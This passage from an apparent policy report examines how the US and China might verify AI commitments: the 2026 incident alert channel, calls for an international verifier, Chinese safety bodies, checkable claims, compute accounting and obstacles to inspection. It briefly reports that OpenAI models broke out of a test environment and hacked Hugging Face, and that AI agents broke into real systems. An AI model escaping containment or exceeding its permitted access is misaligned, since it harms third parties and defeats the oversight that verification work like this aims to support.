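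A first trial could use logs from six months earlier, which would reveal less about a company's current plans. The company could give the same two weeks of logs to an institute and a private auditor and ask each to calculate the split separately. If one put capabilities research at 64% and the other at 50%, they would need better definitions before anyone relied on a 15% cap.

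## US-China talks and calls for an international verifier, 2026

Courts can punish a company for giving a false account of its compute, but no such court has power over governments, so they need another way to check each other's claims. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They did not agree to exchange data on compute or training runs, or to accept inspectors. About 20 other countries asked UN members to explore an international institution that could support verification.

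### From the Beijing summit to an alert channel

The two governments had not dealt with each other directly on AI safety for two years when President Trump visited China in May 2026. During the visit, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up an official dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article by AI Safety in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important results. As the next summit approached, however, former US diplomat Kimmel wrote in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that there were still few details of what the dialogue would involve.

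In July 2026 China also moved ahead with its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in Shanghai a year earlier. Li presented it as a way to coordinate rules and standards and to help more countries benefit from AI. His proposal had no system for reporting training runs or inspecting clusters, so the organization would need a very different mandate to become a verifier.

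On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI", so at that point the mechanism was an American proposal.

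Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence" and said both leaders had accepted the term, while the Chinese State Council kept calling it AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

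Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The definition matters in cases like the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that developers all over the world use. A broad definition would have required the US government to warn China. Under Bessent's proposal, a warning would depend on whether officials saw a possible effect on national security, and each government would judge accidents that it had reasons to play down.

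An alert also gives a partner much less information than notice of a training run would. The sender issues it after something has gone wrong and does not have to reveal how much compute the model took to train. This probably made the channel easier to accept.

### The call led by Finland and Norway

On September 21, the day after Bessent made his proposal, the leaders of Finland, Norway and 18 other countries issued a joint statement with the president of the European Commission, published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards,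 "enable verification" and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The signatories did not commit to creating this institution. They also left open whether it would inspect anything itself or only help others do so. The statement does not mention compute or training data, and its thresholds are based on what models can do. The institution would therefore call its members together only after a developer had trained the model. It would also depend on someone reporting the test results promptly and honestly.

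The September 21 list of supporters includes half of the Network's members: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. The other half (the United States, the UK, France, Japan and South Korea) had not backed the idea, and neither had China. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Without the United States and China, the supporters had little direct authority over the companies that train most frontier models. The EU is the main exception because of its AI Act.

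Some of these aims reappeared in Paris on November 9, when governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026). Three days later, Britain and Norway published a statement of intent on AI whose subjects include compute, AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). "Compute" in such an agreement can mean access to data centers as easily as information about them, so the word alone doesn't show that the two governments will exchange data on training runs.

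### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Safety institutes do this kind of work. Whether the exchange took place has not been established.

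AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the meeting, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. President Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in 2024, about decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment would be very hard to verify, because an outsider would need to know how an army's command systems work and whether the person approving a decision had time to consider it. Neither government is likely to share that information.

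The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), describes a more general appeal by Xi for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping the technology under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but this remains unconfirmed.

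| Event | Agreed | Only proposed or expected | Compute or training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | No agreement with the United States | Coordination of rules and standards, wider access to AI | No reporting system in Li's proposal |
| Bessent's talks with He, September 20 | To continue the dialogue | Alerts about AI incidents | None in the public accounts |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 21 | A joint appeal, not binding | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, an international institution | Not mentioned |
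| Washington summit, September 24–26 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | The definition of an incident was left for later | None in the announcements |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 19 | Human involvement in military decisions | Exchange of testing practices | None in the public accounts |

### Chinese counterparts to the institutes

China has no single body like UK AISI. The nearest official counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research organizations launched in February 2025. It is a coalition of universities and state-backed institutions, and much of its purpose is to represent China in discussions abroad. Its members and other Chinese organizations do the technical work:

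- **The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)**, a research body under the industry ministry, tests AI products and helps write standards.
- **Shanghai AI Laboratory** evaluates frontier models for dangerous capabilities and also develops models of its own.
- **The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI)**, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, works on both technical safety and policy.

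This structure makes exchange harder. UK AISI can agree to share a test with CAISI because each can make commitments for its own staff. A coalition can discuss methods, but it may not be able to promise that another organization will share its results. A foreign partner also may not know which ministry has to approve the release of sensitive data. Shanghai AI Laboratory also has a conflict of interest, because a foreign institute that gave it a good test of dangerous capabilities would be giving the test to a developer.

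According to AI Safety in China, the country's first national standards on AI security focus more on present harms than on emerging frontier risks. Chinese tests might therefore measure different risks from those that UK AISI tests for.

China's absence from the Network adds to these difficulties. Its specialists did not take part in the joint exercises, where friendly institutes resolved a disagreement by exchanging code and logs. A British and a Chinese evaluator who disagreed about a model's ability to attack computers would probably be much less willing to share their logs.

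The exclusion affects the two sides unequally. CAISI and J-AISI have tested Chinese models without China's help because the developers published the weights. A Chinese institute can't do the same with the leading American models, which it can use only through a public service, if at all, and with the safeguards on. China would therefore gain more from an exchange of test results, while the United States could learn more from hearing how Chinese developers test models before release.

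Countries can still exchange information outside the Network. China and Britain have held an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the United States and China share information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities, using the official dialogue for sensitive matters and meetings of nongovernmental experts for the rest. It places particular value on methods of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. The two countries could compare such methods without disclosing how their developers train models. But they would probably withhold their best methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities.

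### Turning goals into checkable claims

Researchers from both countries have begun to work on verification together. On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve people, including Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Wang Dong of Peking University. The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and examines how general goals for AI can become "concrete, checkable claims". It argues that verification could let governments cooperate on more risks, because each could be more confident that the other was keeping its word.

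The need for this step is easy to see from the Shenzhen agreement. "AI stays under human control" is a goal, and two governments could argue forever about whether they had reached it. A checkable claim has to identify a particular system or site, a period, and a result that would show the claim to be false. Here are some invented examples:

| Goal | Checkable claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
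| Avoid a secret race to larger models | Site A ran no training job above 10^25 FLOP from January to March | Computing that the declared workloads do not explain |
| Release only tested models | The model on sale has the same weights as the one an institute tested | Two different hashes |
| Warn others of accidents | The government sent an alert within 24 hours of learning about each listed type of incident | An earlier internal record of the incident |

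Each claim is narrower than the goal it serves. A developer could satisfy the claim about Site A by moving the training to Site B, and a company could truthfully say that an institute had tested its model even if the model had failed. Negotiators would therefore need to choose a set of claims that together leave few ways around the goal.

Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as three complementary approaches to checking claims. Other researchers' methods fit these categories fairly well. Log audits, site visits and staff interviews are forms of oversight, FlashProve is a proof-based method, and secure chips, network taps and power sensors are infrastructure.

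The claim about Site A shows why a combination could work better than any one approach. Suppose the site is the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, which delivers about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to explain at least:

6.2 × 10^25 − 1.0 × 10^25 = 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 84% of the total

If proofs covered the computing used to serve customers, and this was 60% of the total, auditors would need to explain only another 24% from the logs. The total would come from power sensors. These figures ignore measurement error, which would raise the share that needed explaining, and assume that proofs become efficient enough for everyday use on large models.

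Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing. They also consider how the two sides could develop verification tools that both trust. That may be the paper's most practical subject for now, because American and Chinese engineers could build a power sensor together and test it against attacks without either government first agreeing to install it.

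### Levels and records of verification

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) comes from a program of the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also worked on the Safe AI Forum paper, led the work. The contributors include CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, as well as the British Standards Institution. They did not write on behalf of any government, but their participation suggests that verification is an acceptable subject among the Chinese companies and research bodies whose cooperation it would need.

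Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, start from the problem that outsiders cannot tell from a company's own statements whether it has put its safeguards fully into practice. They propose checking at three levels:

| Level | What the verifier examines | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Review of commitments | Safety promises and records of compliance | Developers' safety frameworks under California's SB 53 |
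| Behavioral verification | How a model or a whole system behaves | Tests by UK AISI and CAISI |
| Technical verification | Evidence from hardware, or from audits that protect private data | Prototypes |

These levels classify verification by what the verifier looks at, whereas Shih and colleagues classify it by how the verifier checks, so the two schemes overlap. An auditor's visit, for example, is a form of oversight, but the auditor could use it to review a company's promises or to examine its hardware. Qiao and colleagues ask governments only to "explore" technical verification, which is reasonable given the state of the prototypes.

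They also list what a verification record should contain: the commitment, the body that assessed it, the scope of the tests, the risks found, the measures taken, the remaining risks, any third-party verification and a review date. Verifiers would reassess the model after a major new version and retest it after the developer fixed a problem.

An institute could already fill in much of such a record. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the record would list UK AISI as the assessor, a simulated company network with the model's safeguards off as the scope, and success in all 12 runs as the finding. The entry for remaining risk would be harder to fill in, because those runs did not measure how well the safeguards work. Recording that gap would prevent a company from presenting the test as a judgment on the released product.

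The suggested record has no entry for training compute, the number of chips or the dates of a training run, partly because Qiao and colleagues define frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for parameters or compute. A government could receive a complete record and still not know whether the model took 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP to train. The compute figure and the method of counting it would add two lines to the record, but no one could check them until technical verification was much more advanced.

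The report is more immediately relevant to the incident channel. Qiao and colleagues recommend common reporting fields, specialist contacts in each country, criteria for escalating a case and response deadlines. Neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly announced any of these by mid-November. Of the 24 countries the report assesses, only about a quarter had reasonably stable systems for reporting incidents and near misses as of August 31, 2026, and fewer than 30% had them for cross-border warnings and exercises. The assessment relies on public information, so it could miss confidential arrangements. It also leaves out military AI, the subject of the clearest agreement between Trump and Xi.

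### Three possible arrangements

Governments could assign verification to a new international body, as the Finnish-Norwegian call suggests exploring. They could build on a network of national institutes, which Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, favors. Or the United States and China could deal with each other directly.

| | New international body | Network of national institutes | Direct US-China exchange |
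|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Whatever members agree to provide | Models that companies volunteer; no compute data so far | Each government's own information, if it chooses to share |
| Technical skill | None until it hires staff | High in a few members | Depends on which agencies take part |
| Neutrality | Potentially the highest | Low from China's point of view | None, but each side has reason to check the other |
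| Speed | Probably years | Months for testing methods | Potentially hours for an alert |

A new body would have the best claim to neutrality if both China and the United States joined and neither controlled its staff or budget, but that is a big condition. China already has its own organization, and a separate one created by Western governments could leave the world with two bodies that recognize different standards. A new body would also take time, and if it needed as long as the IAEA did to agree on inspections, AI developers would probably train many generations of models in the meantime. Its main weakness is that it could not inspect Chinese and American clusters if the two countries did not join, however good its inspectors were.

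The Network could help sooner because it already has evaluators, software and a guide to good practice. It also lets each government keep its secrets and share only methods or conclusions. These are strong reasons to use it to agree on how to test models and count compute, but much weaker reasons to make it a verifier between rivals. Its members are parts of governments, China is not among them, and both UK AISI and CAISI have a national security mission. A Chinese official would have little reason to accept their word about a Chinese cluster, and American officials would feel the same about CAICT.

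Direct exchange has moved fastest so far. Washington and Beijing agreed on the alert channel within a week of Bessent's public proposal, although making it work will be much harder. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American research institute IAPS, sets out a fuller structure. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, for both military and civilian matters. The format would follow an existing agreement under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea, and would include a joint review after each incident. These reviews could give the two sides practice in examining evidence together, which they would need for any later verification.

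This arrangement's weakness is its dependence on the relationship between two governments. Kimmel recalls that earlier talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or collapsed over unrelated issues. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that competition over chips and military uses of AI will make the new talks vulnerable to worries about access and verification. Other countries would also be left out, although an accident in an American or Chinese data center could affect them.

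For now, it is probably best to use the direct channel for alerts and the Network for working out testing and counting methods. The Network should publish those methods so that Chinese specialists can use and criticize them. A new body would become worthwhile once the United States and China had agreed on something for it to verify.

Britain could connect these efforts, since it coordinates the Network and holds the G20 presidency in 2027. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, considers this opportunity. The G20 includes the United States and China, which both signed principles on emerging technologies around its ministerial meeting in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China stand on AI safety*. But the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reports, so a British proposal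 for inspections would probably fail. A proposal for a common definition of a serious incident might succeed, because it would help the alert channel work without creating a new authority.

### Why either power might refuse inspection

After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He has also resisted calls to slow development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, so his administration has little reason to support inspectors who would enforce a limit.

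Even if American officials changed their minds, they would face practical problems. Since Biden's order ended, developers have not been federally required to report their training runs, so the government might have to pass a law or persuade companies before it could declare anything. Inspecting a leading American laboratory would also bring foreign specialists close to model weights that would be very valuable to China if stolen.

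China's strongest reason to refuse is the dispute over chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and tightened the rules again shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disagreement remained unresolved. A full register of Chinese clusters would show American officials how many restricted chips had reached China and where they were, and the serial numbers could help trace the suppliers. China would therefore be helping to enforce controls it wants removed. Kimmel notes that Chinese state media already accuse the United States of confusing AI safety with a "geopolitical blockade".

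An amnesty for chips already in China could reduce this problem, but it would reward smuggling and be hard to defend in Washington. Inspectors could instead report only whether a cluster's total was below a limit, and keep the chips' types and serial numbers secret. That would require an inspector China trusted not to share those details with the United States, and a way to prevent an owner from counting the same chips at two sites.

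Military secrecy could complicate inspections in both countries. Both have now acknowledged that their armed forces use AI in decisions, and some models and data centers could serve both commercial and military customers. Either government could open only its civilian sites to inspectors, but the excluded sites would be an obvious place for a forbidden training run.

Governments can reconsider when the risks look different. Trump and Xi went from no official AI dialogue to an alert channel in about four months, during a year when AI agents broke into real systems. A serious accident might make going without inspections seem worse than accepting them. But an agreement negotiated in a crisis would need methods that already worked, and the two countries have not tested any together. They could begin with a joint experiment on a public model, following the example of the 1988 nuclear tests. Neither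 side would have to reveal a secret model, a military site or the origin of its chips.
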